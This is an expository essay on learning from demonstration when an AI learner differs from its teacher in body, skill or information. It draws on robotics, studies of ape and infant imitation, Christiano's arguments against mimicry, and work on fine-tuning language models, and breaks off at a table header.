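# Rewarding effects instead of copying actions when an AI differs from its teachers

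## What can be copied from a demonstration, and how learner and teacher can differ

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods for training an AI system, the learner, on examples of a teacher, or demonstrator, doing a task. The teacher may be a person, another robot or another program. Designers can train the learner to repeat the teacher's actions, or they can reward it for producing the same effects on the world, by whatever actions. The two approaches often give similar results when teacher and learner have the same body, skill and information, but they can give very different results when any of these differ.

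Take laundry. A person hanging up a wet cloth uses both hands, one at each corner. Salhotra, Liu and Sukhatme (2023), in *Learning Robot Manipulation from Cross-Morphology Demonstration*, wanted a robot with one arm and one gripper to learn a task of this kind, draping a cloth over a plank, from a teacher with two grippers (in their experiments, a simulated one). No single action of the robot's takes the cloth from one moment of the demonstration to the next. It needs several, and on the way the cloth passes through positions that the demonstration never contained. So Salhotra and colleagues ignored the teacher's actions and kept only a record of the cloth, stored as the positions of many points on it. They then searched for one-armed actions a₀, a₁, … that make this distance as small as possible:

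‖s_goal − s_H‖

Here s_goal is the cloth's final arrangement in the demonstration and s_H is its arrangement after the robot's last action. The search produced sequences of the robot's own actions, which became training examples, and further practice in simulation improved on them. The resulting system beat the rival methods by up to 24% on the measure used, and it worked on a real robot arm without further training.

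A *state* is the condition of the world at one moment, such as where each point of the cloth is. An *action* is a command the learner can issue, such as "grip here, carry to there". A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each situation. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens. The learner is trained to raise the total reward over a whole attempt, usually r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less.

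*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to output the action the teacher took in each situation. It needs a record of the teacher's actions, and the learner must be able to take those actions. In *reinforcement learning*, the learner tries things, collects reward and shifts towards whatever earned more. It doesn't need a teacher, but somebody has to write the reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward the teacher appears to be pursuing from the teacher's behaviour, and the learner can then train on that reward. However, many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, someone who hangs up a cloth may want it dry, or may just want it off the floor.

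Many AI systems learn by copying people. Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures and translation systems copy translators, with reinforcement learning and game-playing programs as the main exceptions. Copying also appeals to people worried about safety. In *Imitation-based agent*, Yudkowsky describes an AI that always outputs the closest match to what a reference human would do, and suggests that this might exclude many undesirable behaviours that the human would clearly avoid. Christiano's concern was that such methods might simply stop working when scaled up.

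### Four things a learner can reproduce

The one-armed robot could aim at any of the following.

- The motion. Two hands pinch two corners, lift together, move forward and let go. With one hand, the robot could copy the right hand's part and would end up holding a cloth by its corner.
- The path the object takes. The cloth rises spread out, crosses above the plank and comes down on both sides of it. What the hands did is now irrelevant, but a single gripper still can't hold two corners up at once, so the robot can only approximate the path.
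- The final state. The cloth lies across the plank. The robot can drape one corner, let go and come back for the other. Salhotra and colleagues chose this target.
- The purpose. The cloth should get dry. If there is no plank, the back of a chair will do, and so will a tumble dryer.

Further down the list, the learner has more freedom and the demonstration gives it less direct evidence. A camera can record a motion, a path or a final state, but a person or program has to infer the purpose and may get it wrong. Roboticists have begun to test this inference separately. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) grades robots on a similar scale that runs from motion to intent.

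### Imitation and emulation

Psychologists needed these distinctions before roboticists did, because they wanted to know what apes and children learn from watching others. Carpenter and Call's *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes* describes a 1987 experiment in which Michael Tomasello and colleagues let chimpanzees watch another chimpanzee use a two-step technique to fetch out-of-reach food with a T-shaped tool. The observers learned to use the tool, unlike chimpanzees who had seen no demonstration, but they did not copy the two steps. Tomasello later called this kind of learning *emulation*: the observer learns what result is possible and reaches it in its own way. *Imitation*, in the narrow sense, reproduces the form of the behaviour. *Processes of social learning in the tool use of chimpanzees* reports a later experiment that compared children and chimpanzees using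 a rake. The children used whichever technique the adult had shown them, while the chimpanzees behaved the same way regardless of which one they had seen.

*Cultural Learning Redux* (Tomasello, 2016) adds mimicry, which copies bodily movements without regard to their goal, and reserves "imitative learning" for copying both the actions and the goal. Carpenter and Call prefer to list the parts of a demonstration: actions, results, goals and, in a later revision, context. Emulation copies only the result, while "goal emulation" copies what the demonstrator was trying to do, even if she failed.

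The list of four in the laundry case splits their "result" into a path and an end state, and an old dispute shows why this distinction is useful. Andrew Whiten and colleagues gave apes a locked box and found that chimpanzees and gorillas copied some of the demonstrator's actions, such as twisting one of the locking devices. Tomasello objected that the apes might have learned only that the device could twist, which is a fact about the object. Copying the movement of a hand can look the same to an observer as copying the movement of the object it holds.

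*Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995) provides the best evidence that an observer can work out the purpose of an act without seeing its result. Forty 18-month-olds, in four groups of ten, were each given five unfamiliar toys. One group watched an adult succeed, for instance at pulling a small dumbbell apart. Another watched the adult try and fail three times, as a hand slipped off the end. The infants who had seen only failures then completed the act in 40 of 50 trials, against 38 of 50 for those who had seen it done. Two control groups, which saw neither the act nor an attempt at it, completed it in 12 and 10 trials. Meltzoff then built a device with pincers that traced the same failed pull. The dumbbell was pulled apart by 60% of the infants who watched a person fail, but only 10% of those who watched the device. Critics have suggested that infants can tell the right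 action from the toys themselves, which may partly explain the results for some of these toys. Tomasello replies that similar results occur in word learning, where a child attaches a new verb to an act the adult never managed to perform, and where the toy's shape doesn't help.

A 2002 experiment by György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király studied the copying of means rather than ends. Infants of 14 months watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Later, 69% of the infants used their own heads if the adult's hands had been free, but only 21% did if she had been holding a blanket around herself with both hands. The natural reading is that infants who saw the blanket treated the head touch as a workaround for busy hands, and didn't copy it because their own hands were free.

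That reading is less certain than its fame suggests. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* reports the same gap (71% against 29%). But when infants first had time to get used to the set-up, 73% copied the head touch even though the adult's hands were occupied, which suggests distraction more than reasoning. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* reviews another explanation, that infants copy the head touch when the adult's hands rest on the table, where infants must also put their own hands to lean forward. Tomasello answers that later studies found the effect with other tasks. Whatever explains the infants' behavior, the experiment illustrates that any learner has to decide whether an odd action is part of the task or due to the teacher's circumstances.

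Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, varied whether learners could see inside a box. A demonstrator poked a stick into a hole in the top, which achieved nothing because a barrier lay beneath it, and then into a hole in the front, which retrieved a reward. Learners could see that the first step was useless only when the box was clear. Chimpanzees who began with an opaque box put a median of 59% of their pokes into the useless hole, and this fell to 6% when the same animals moved to the clear box. Three- and four-year-old children put between 70% and 80% of their pokes into the useless hole with either box, even though the experimenter had left the room and told them to do whatever they thought necessary.

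The children, like the chimpanzees, may have been acting sensibly. Horner and Whiten suspect that the children took the repeated pokes to be deliberate, and Tomasello thinks that children copy partly to belong. *Over-imitation*, a review of the research that followed, reports that adults copy unnecessary steps too. Copying steps without understanding them can also be useful. Heyes (2024), in *Imitation*, gives the example of cassava, a plant that contains cyanide. People in many cultures make it safe by a long sequence of cutting, soaking and drying, with little insight into why the sequence works. A cook who skipped the steps that looked pointless could poison the family. Yet Heyes doubts that imitation matters much for technical skill in general, and cites groups of people building towers from raw spaghetti, who improved just as much from seeing the previous group's finished tower as from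 watching it go up. I suspect from these two cases that imitation matters less when people can see their mistakes at once, as they can when a tower falls over.

The harm from badly prepared cassava may show only later, and by then it is hard to trace to the missing step.

### The correspondence problem

Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn stated the general problem for robotics. A demonstrator starts somewhere and passes through a series of sub-goals. The imitator, whose body may differ, must find its own actions that lead from a corresponding start through corresponding sub-goals. The task therefore depends on what counts as corresponding. *The Correspondence Problem* observes that the mapping looks obvious between two animals of the same species, with left arm matched to left arm and tail to tail. Someone has to choose the mapping when a one-armed robot imitates a person.

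The choice takes the form of a metric, which measures how far the imitation is from the original. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues distinguish three kinds in *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*. An action metric compares movements and gestures, a state metric compares body postures (a narrower use of "state" than the one above), and an effect metric compares what happened to the objects. The designer needs a map between the two bodies to use either of the first two. *Action state and effect metrics for robot imitation* describes tables that can link one of the demonstrator's joints to several of the imitator's, or several to one.

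Effect metrics avoid the map between bodies, but they don't settle what to do. Suppose the demonstrator pushes a block from the 10 cm mark on a table to the 30 cm mark, and the learner's block starts at 25 cm. Write x for a starting position and x′ for a final one, with M for the demonstrator (the "model") and I for the imitator. Matching the displacement means

x′_I = x_I + (x′_M − x_M) = 25 + 20 = 45 cm,

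while matching the absolute position means x′_I = x′_M = 30 cm. A third metric looks at the block's place among other objects, and asks for a triangle with the same angles as the demonstrator's. Rotation raises the same question, since the learner can match the amount of turn or the final orientation. When both start from the same layout and move things in the same order, all these metrics agree, so the demonstration alone can't reveal which one the teacher had in mind. From different layouts, it is generally impossible to satisfy them all. Alissandrakis and colleagues picked the metrics by hand, and accept that there may be no unique correct choice.

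How often the learner is compared with the teacher also matters. In *Do as I Do*, by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, simulated robot arms with different numbers of joints tried to follow a three-jointed arm as it folded up counter-clockwise. The score was the distance between the tips of the two arms. When only the last stage was scored, one imitator put its tip in the right place by folding every joint clockwise. This solution was valid by the metric, but whether it was good depends on whether the way the arm folded mattered.

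Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2001), in *Like Me?*, argue that achieving corresponding effects is both necessary and sufficient for successful imitation. Their account covers dance only because it also counts sequences of effects, and they concede that whether an imitation succeeds depends on the criteria someone applies. Heyes writes that emulation has no correspondence problem, since an observer can move the objects around until they look like the demonstrator's. The disagreement is mostly about words, because Heyes uses "correspondence problem" to mean matching a movement one sees to a movement one feels. Emulation does avoid that problem, but the learner must still choose which effect to match, since the block at 25 cm could go to either of two places.

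### How learner and teacher can differ

A difference in bodies is the easiest mismatch to notice. The one-armed robot lacks an action that the demonstration depends on, and it can't acquire that action through practice. Different tools can cause a similar problem even when learner and teacher have identical bodies. Carpenter and Call mention an observer who fishes for termites with a stick more or less flexible than the demonstrator's and has to adjust the movement.

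A weaker learner has the right kind of body but less strength, precision or reliability. One of Meltzoff's toys was a plastic square that fitted over a wooden peg. Six of the ten infants who had watched an adult do this correctly could not do it themselves, and the video recordings showed that they had trouble with dexterity. A robot with an unsteady gripper has much the same problem when it tries to stack blocks as a practised teacher does.

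Copying actions can also hold back a learner that is more capable than its teacher. The infants could use their hands and the adult in the blanket could not, so copying her would have meant taking on her handicap. Behaviour cloning has this problem because it trains the learner to match the teacher's action, even when the learner could take a better one that the teacher never took. For example, a four-armed robot that cloned a two-handed person would hang up laundry with two arms idle.

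Finally, the learner and teacher may have different information even if their bodies and skills are the same. Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees had the same hands and the same stick for both boxes, but what they copied changed with what they could see. A learner that knows less than its teacher may have good reason to keep steps that look useless, because it can't tell which ones matter. It may also miss the cue behind an action. A person who feels a wet cloth slipping will tighten their grip, and a robot trained on video of this learns the tighter grip without the feeling that prompted it. A learner that knows more than its teacher can safely drop steps, provided it knows more about the part that matters. Several of these differences can occur together. For example, a robot arm may be stronger than its teacher but clumsier, have one hand fewer, and be unable to feel the cloth.

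## Why an exact copy is the wrong target for a less able learner

Copying can make a less skilled learner do much worse than its teacher, even when the two have the same kind of body. In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano describes a robot that copies its teacher most exactly by failing every time.

A human shows a robot how to stack some blocks. The human succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can let the pile collapse too, in a way that an observer can hardly tell from the human's failures. The designer wants a slow, successful stack, which the human never produces.

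Christiano names three natural ways to define the best copy, and says that a robot that always fails scores best on each. One is the chance that the robot and the human do the same thing. Suppose the robot lets the pile collapse with probability f and otherwise stacks slowly. The chance that it matches the human on a random trial is then 0.05 × f, which rises from zero if it never fails to 5% if it always does.

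Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(robot ‖ human) = Σ R(b) ln [R(b) / H(b)]

The sum runs over the behaviours b, and R(b) and H(b) are the probabilities that the robot and the human produce each one. For a robot that always fails, the divergence is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For a robot that always stacks slowly, H(b) is zero and the divergence is infinite. Even one slow success in a thousand trials makes it infinite, so the robot has to fail every time to get a finite score.

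The last is how hard it is to tell the robot from the human. Suppose a judge sees one trial, by the robot or the human with equal odds, and must say which it was. If the robot always fails, the judge does best to answer "robot" for a collapse and "human" for a standing stack, and is right 97.5% of the time. If the robot always stacks slowly, the judge is never wrong. The argument is slightly weaker here than Christiano makes it, because a robot that fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly does as well against this judge as one that always fails. Always failing is strictly best only if the judge has to state a probability and is penalized more for confident mistakes.

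Behaviour cloning usually minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(human ‖ robot). This divergence is infinite whatever this robot does, because the robot never finishes in 3 seconds, so we can't use it to rank the robot's options. In practice, a robot trained on the human's commands would probably try to stack at the human's speed and drop the blocks.

A human may be more capable than a robot even when both control the same body. Christiano considers a human who operates the robot by remote control, so that the human and the robot's own program issue commands in the same format. This settles what it means to be "in the robot's situation", but the human may still be quicker or steadier than the program.

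### Matching a result and maximising it

The ranking depends on how finely the designer describes the behaviour. If the designer records only whether the stack stands or falls, the human's record is 95% "stands" and 5% "falls", and a slow success counts as "stands". The divergence for always succeeding slowly then drops to ln(1/0.95), about 0.05 nats, while the divergence for always failing is still 3.0.

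| What the robot does | Agreement, with speed recorded | Divergence, with speed recorded | Agreement, stands or falls only | Divergence, stands or falls only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lets the pile collapse | 5% | 3.0 nats | 5% | 3.0 nats |
| Always stacks in 10 seconds | 0% | infinite | 95% | 0.05 nats |

With the effect metrics in the previous section, the designer chooses what counts as the same result. Here, that choice determines whether the robot learns to stack blocks or drop them.

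The divergence is still 0.05, and to match the human's results exactly, the robot would have to drop 5% of its stacks on purpose. Matching outcomes means aiming for the teacher's success rate, whereas maximising them means aiming for the highest rate the learner can reach. Both aims lead the learner to improve as long as it succeeds less often than the teacher. The divergence shrinks as the robot's success rate rises towards 95%, and grows again once the robot passes that rate.

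A designer could also keep speed in the description, but count a slow stack as closer to a fast stack than to a heap of blocks. One participant in a later online discussion of the argument suggested the Wasserstein metric, which measures how much one set of behaviours must change to match another. If a fast stack is at distance 1 from a slow one, and any stack is at distance 10 from a heap, then constant slow success scores 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45, against 9.5 for constant failure. A slow robot that drops 5% of its stacks still gets the lowest score, 0.95. This method works well for blocks, but somebody has to choose the distances, and the same participant allowed that there may be no good metric for something like written answers to questions.

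Copying by matching also has a well-known form that uses rewards. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed or its distance from other cars, with unknown weights w. Write μ for the average total of each feature over an attempt. If the learner's totals equal the expert's, then

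w · μ_learner = w · μ_expert

whatever the weights are, so the learner does as well as the expert without anyone having to find the true reward. It also does no better. As Christiano points out in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the method reproduces every quirk of the expert's that the features can measure. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, showed that a learner can beat the expert if the designer also knows, for each feature, whether more of it is good or bad.

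Christiano makes a similar distinction in *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*. A "liberal" learner works out what the expert wants and pursues it, perhaps by very different means. A "conservative" learner tries to do at least as well as the expert according to every preference in some large class, which in effect forces it to copy the expert closely. The slow robot can't meet the conservative standard if any preference in the class rewards speed. Christiano still leans towards the conservative version because he doesn't trust a program's guess about human values to judge behaviour very unlike anything a human has done.

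### Meeting halfway

If the robot can't move towards the human, perhaps the human can move towards the robot. A demonstrator who took 10 seconds over the blocks would give the robot something it could copy. But the demonstrator first has to know which ways of doing the task are within the robot's reach. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes a game for finding this out, with three players: a human demonstrator, the learner, and a second AI system that acts as evaluator. (Christiano calls them Hugh, Arthur and Eva.)

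1. The human and the learner each attempt the task.
2. The evaluator examines both attempts and guesses which is which. Training rewards it for guessing correctly.
3. Training rewards the learner when the evaluator mistakes its attempt for the human's. The learner gets no reward for completing the task as such.
4. The human always completes the task and, subject to that, tries to make the evaluator mistake the attempt for the learner's.
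5. The players repeat this, adjusting as they go, until one of them is stuck.

The game extends generative adversarial networks, in which one network imitates real data and another tries to tell the imitations from the real data. In the game, the human changes the demonstrations to suit the imitator, whereas in those networks the real data stay fixed.

In the block-stacking example, the evaluator might learn that any stack finished in 3 seconds is the human's, so the human would slow down to 10 seconds. The human's attempts would then stand out only because the stack stays up. The learner could therefore gain by making its own stack stay up, which it can do at that speed. This step needs an evaluator that can tell success from failure, and Christiano assumes one.

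The learner ends up able to do any task in the "intersection" of its abilities and the human's. Christiano defines the intersection by how the evaluator could sort all the ways of achieving a task into two piles, "human" and "learner". The scheme fails if the human can't find any way in the "learner" pile and the learner can't find any in the "human" pile. A task is in the intersection if the evaluator can't learn such a sorting.

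The intersection can be much weaker than either the human or the learner. If the human can move only by walking and the learner only by crawling, both can move but the intersection can't. On Christiano's definition, though, this depends on what the evaluator sees. An evaluator that saw only where each player started and finished couldn't tell walking from crawling, so the intersection could move. Limiting what the evaluator sees has the same effect as recording only "stands" or "falls".

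*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* illustrates the human's part with a video game. The designer wants a program to score as many points as possible without doing anything a human player wouldn't do. The human sometimes collects stars, which the program cannot learn to do. Under Abbeel and Ng's method, the evaluator may learn the rule that any player who collects a star is human. The program then trains to get stars, fails, and may finish with very few points even though it could have scored as highly as the human. In Christiano's version, the human looks at the evaluator's rule, stops collecting stars, and aims for a high score by other means. The evaluator then has to find a new rule, and the process repeats.

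The human in this example has to understand the evaluator's rule well enough to know what would look like the learner's work. That is easy if the rule is a weighted sum of features, because a person can read the weights, but much harder if the rule is inside a large neural network. Christiano suggests trial and error, more transparent evaluators, or evaluators trained to explain their guesses, and says it is hard to know how difficult this will be without trying it.

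Knowing the rule isn't enough either, because the program may move through the game in ways that a person's hands can't reproduce. Performing a task within someone else's limits can be much harder than just performing it, since it requires knowing in detail what they can and can't do. A fluent speaker faces this problem when explaining a tax form using only the 300 words a beginner knows. Christiano proposes giving AI tools to the human, such as a game character that obeys instructions like "move to point X".

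Christiano also notes that work on adversarial networks shows that the evaluator and imitator must be kept roughly equal in strength. Success in the game only brings the learner up to the abilities it shares with the human. To reach the learner's full abilities, the human would need help from assistants trained in earlier rounds, and Christiano says he is unsure how often that would work.

### Teachers that adapt to the learner

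Later experiments tested part of this idea using programs as teachers. This removes the hardest step, because designers can retrain a program to suit the learner. Christiano's robot lacked speed and the learner in most of these experiments lacked information, but copying fails in much the same way in both cases.

*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) gives two small examples. In the first, opening the correct one of two doors earns 1 point, and listening at the doors to find out which is correct loses 0.1. The teacher already has this information, so it never listens. A learner that copies it never listens either, so it picks a door at random and earns 0.5 on average, whereas listening first would earn 0.9. In the second example, listening isn't possible, and the left door earns 2 when it is correct while the right door earns 1. The copying learner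 again picks at random and averages 0.75, although always choosing left would average 1. To address this, Li and colleagues train the teacher by reinforcement learning and pull it back towards the learner's behaviour after each round.

Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, subtracted a penalty from the teacher's reward wherever the learner could not reproduce its actions:

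teacher's reward = task reward − KL(teacher ‖ learner)

One test was a maze with a safe path through lava, where the learner could not tell path from lava. The penalised teacher walked around the outside, and its learner reached the goal in every test run. In another test, a simulated drone had to avoid pillars. The teacher knew where the pillars were and the learner had only a camera. All the teachers succeeded more than 98% of the time, yet behaviour cloning produced a learner that succeeded 5% of the time. With the penalty, the teacher learned to point the camera where it was flying, and the learner's success rate rose to 46%. When a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer, the corresponding figures were 16% and 88%. The penalty deserves only part of the credit, because the same system without it already reached 38% with the drone and 61% with the drawer. (Teacher and learner shared some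 network layers in both versions.)

*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) comes closer to Christiano's intersection by training the teacher to act only on information that the learner could also recover from its own observations. In one task, the goal lay in one of the four corners of a grid, and only the teacher could see which. A learner trained by behaviour cloning from an ordinary teacher succeeded 24% of the time in this task and 12% in a second grid task. With the restricted teacher, both figures rose to 100%. Messikommer and colleagues' penalty method reached 37% and 74%, and made the teacher slightly worse.

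In the process, the restricted teacher lost its knowledge of the goal's location. When Mammadov and colleagues tried to read that location from the teacher's internal representation, they were right 25.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. The teacher therefore has to search the corners, as the learner does. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a teacher also reached 100% in both grid tasks, so copying an unsuitable teacher was worse than having none. The restricted teacher brought an advantage only in two harder tasks, with 98% against 78% in one of them.

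In a robotics competition task closer to the blocks, the learner was also clumsier than its teacher. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from an Imitable Teacher*, trained a simulated arm to push letter-shaped pegs into slots with about 4 mm of clearance. Their scripted teacher almost always succeeded, but its demonstrations were poor training data. It paused for up to 25 steps to let things settle, and the learner, which had no memory, learned to hold whenever the scene was still and so kept holding. One trained network scored 0 out of 240, typically because it held a correctly placed peg until time ran out. The teacher also gripped each peg exactly where it had planned, so it never showed how to handle a crooked grip, which the learner often had.

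The team shortened the pauses and had the teacher deliberately grip off-centre and make mistakes, then recover from them. The official score on this task rose from 0.44 to 0.82, with the same network and 32% more data. Extra data can't explain all of the gain, since one intermediate version solved 61 of 80 trials with slightly fewer examples than its predecessor, which had solved 34. Some of the gain probably came from extra episodes in which the learner began the task and the teacher took over when it got into trouble. The team found all of these problems by going through failed attempts by hand, and a human demonstrator would have to do the same work to adapt demonstrations to the learner.

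### Two ways to maximise instead

When no method of doing the task is available to both teacher and learner, Christiano falls back on maximising over either outcomes or actions. To maximise over outcomes, the designer might use inverse reinforcement learning to infer that the human wanted a standing stack, then reward the robot for producing one. Maximising over actions means that a rater watches the robot and scores how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour, and the robot trains to raise that score.

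A reward of 1 for a standing stack and 0 for a heap favours a robot that takes its 10 seconds, and a sensible rater would also score the slow stack higher than the collapse. Neither method needs a demonstration that the robot can reproduce, but both depend on a good judgement of what matters. The demonstrations may not provide that judgement, because a human who always stacks quickly and well never shows how much speed is worth giving up for stability.

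Christiano calls maximisation a sensible response, and the only one people really understood at the time, but he still wanted to repair direct imitation because he worried about what strong maximisers might do. A copying system is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", and Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, still defend imitation of humans against arguments that it could lead to extinction. But the blocks example weakens the simple form of that guarantee, because a robot that can't copy exactly has to approximate, and its behaviour then depends on how it approximates.

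It is less clear how often a learner ends up in this position. In the same online discussion, the participant who suggested the Wasserstein metric asked whether the robot was physically limited or its model was too small to represent what the human does. The participant thought remote control should deal with a physical limit, and that model size seemed unlikely to be a big issue. Christiano also wrote in the discussion that he had mostly been thinking of a different teacher, a human working with AI assistants. Another participant, Wei Dai, explained why that case is harder. If each new model learns from a human assisted by earlier models, the teacher's ability keeps growing and at some point exceeds what the model in training can represent.

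In his direct reply to the question, Christiano extended the problem beyond such teachers. A robot whose body allows the right behaviour may still fail to learn it because it has too little data or its training gets stuck, and he thought AI would probably be able to cause a catastrophe before it could imitate a human exactly. He conceded that some of these obstacles would not leave the robot doing the thing that the human does 5% of the time. This narrows the argument, because failing is the robot's best-scoring option only if the human sometimes fails in a way that the robot can reproduce. If the human never dropped a block, all of the robot's options would have infinite divergence, and the measure would not favour a slow stack over a heap.

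## Language models whose knowledge and ability differ from their teachers'

Suppose a teacher shows a learner how to open a safe. The safe has ten possible codes, and somebody sets a new one each morning and writes it in a notebook in the desk. The teacher already knows the day's code, so the teacher always enters it straight away. A learner that copies this without knowing the code also enters one straight away, and the safe opens 10% of the time. A learner rewarded for opening the safe can discover by trial and error that reading the notebook first works every time, although the teacher never does it.

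This resembles the two-door example in the previous section, with longer odds. Behaviour cloning counts heavily against the better method. Its usual loss is −ln of the probability that the learner gives to the teacher's action. Each code is right on a tenth of days, so the learner does best by giving each one a probability of 1/10, for an average loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. If it reads the notebook first with probability q, only 1 − q is left for the codes, and the loss rises to

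ln 10 − ln(1 − q)

This is 3.0 when q is one half, and infinite for a learner that always reads the notebook and always opens the safe. More demonstrations don't help, because none of them contains the notebook.

### The imitation gap

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, gave this problem its name. The *imitation gap* is the difference between the teacher's policy and the best copy a learner can make from what it observes. They proved that a perfect copier ends up with the average of the teacher's behaviour over all the situations that look the same to the learner:

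π_copy(o) = E[π_teacher(s) | the learner observes o]

Here s is the full state and o is the part the learner sees. In the safe example, the average assigns each code a probability of 1/10.

When a learner can't see what its teacher sees, copying can leave it with an average of the teacher's actions, which can be worse than doing nothing. "Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination" shows this with a task called Poisoned Doors. The first of four doors gives a reward of 1 but needs a long code that never changes. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their order changes every time. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. The copier picks one of the three at random, for an average reward of (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. In the experiments, imitation scored −0.59, and reinforcement learning scored 0 because it almost never guesses the long code. The paper's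 own method, ADVISOR, scored 1, the most that a learner can expect without the teacher's knowledge. ADVISOR copies the teacher where a network trained only to imitate can predict the teacher's action from the learner's observations, and relies on reward elsewhere. The weight on copying is e^(−αd), where d measures how badly that network predicts the teacher and α is a constant.

ADVISOR's advantage was smaller in realistic simulated homes. When the task was to reach a given point, ADVISOR succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 79% for plain reinforcement learning and 77% for imitation. When the task was to find an object, plain reinforcement learning succeeded 32% of the time, ADVISOR 30%, and imitation 14%.

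A copier can also mistake its own guesses for evidence. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, but the safe works just as well. In the demonstrations, the code that the teacher enters is always right. A model trained to predict whole demonstrations therefore learns that the safe opens after someone enters 4, because

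P(code is 4 | 4 entered) = (1 × 0.1) / (1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9) = 1

Predicting that a safe will open after someone enters 4 is correct when that person knows the code. When the learner picks 4 at random, its choice carries no information about the code, so the probability that the safe opens should stay at 0.1. The model still predicts that it will open. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. Their remedy is to treat the learner's own actions as interventions, so that it updates its beliefs only on what happens afterwards.

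In a simulation, a learner imitated an expert who usually plays the best of five slot machines. When the learner treated its own past choices as if the expert had made them, it tended to repeat them, and in two of the three runs shown it settled on a wrong machine. It tried more machines when it treated its choices as interventions, and ended up mostly on the best one in all three runs. These runs only illustrate the mathematics, which doesn't depend on them.

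A language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), can make the same error. Each token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. If it makes up a date, it will probably continue as a writer who knew the date would. The problem is small when the prompt already contains most of what the writer knew. Otherwise, fixing it requires an expert who can say what they would do in situations that the model's own actions have produced. Ortega and colleagues describe learning this from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem.

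### Demonstrations and false confidence

Developers first *pre-train* a language model to predict a huge body of text. They then often *fine-tune* it on example answers written by people or other models. This supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning in which the actions are tokens.

*Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (Leo Gao, 2021) applied the argument about unequal information to language models. If the teachers know more than the model, they seldom ask questions or look things up. The model learns to do so just as seldom, so it guesses at what it doesn't know and writes as confidently as someone who knew, with nothing in the output to mark the guess. If the teachers know less than the model, it learns to gather information it doesn't need. Differences in skill cause the same problem. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its teachers will use a calculator too rarely, even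 if it can see everything they saw.

Gao argues that reinforcement learning has the opposite effect, because an overconfident or underconfident learner earns less reward. This is right for the notebook and the calculator, which raise the success rate. It is less clear for admitting ignorance, because the reward discourages bluffing only if it penalises errors. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a wild guess never does worse than "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead earns −1 and "I don't know" still earns 0, guessing has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above one half.

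Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when the demonstrations contain facts the model doesn't know. (A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) They asked Google's PaLM 2-S model each of a large set of short factual questions 170 times, with varied prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other facts.

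The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and they did their damage once it had learned them. When all the training facts were unknown, test accuracy was 37.5% if training stopped at the best moment and 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. With facts that the model had already got right some of the time, the figures were 43.6% and 43.2%. Long training on unknown facts even damaged knowledge that had been secure. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly, accuracy was only 55.8% afterwards. A simple formula fitted most of the variation:

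accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned)

Both quantities in brackets are shares of the whole training set. The pattern also held for kinds of questions that did not appear in training.

Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers it has no basis for, much as Gao predicted. But *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts, so some of the errors may come from the model repeating those particular answers rather than from a general habit of guessing.

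They also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the resulting model was right on 61.8% of the test questions it chose to answer, compared with 43.0% for a model that answered everything, and its accuracy no longer fell with further training. But it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of the full test right, giving up some correct answers to avoid many wrong ones. The study covers only one model and short answers, and the fix requires the designer to find out what the learner knows before writing the demonstrations.

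### Small models trained on strong models' reasoning

Many developers now use a stronger model as the teacher, a practice called *distillation*. The teacher writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, and the student trains to reproduce it. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten student models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long solutions, full of reflection and reconsideration, with short ones, and a large teacher with a small one. These are the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests, with model sizes in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

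| Student size | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | Large teacher | Small teacher |
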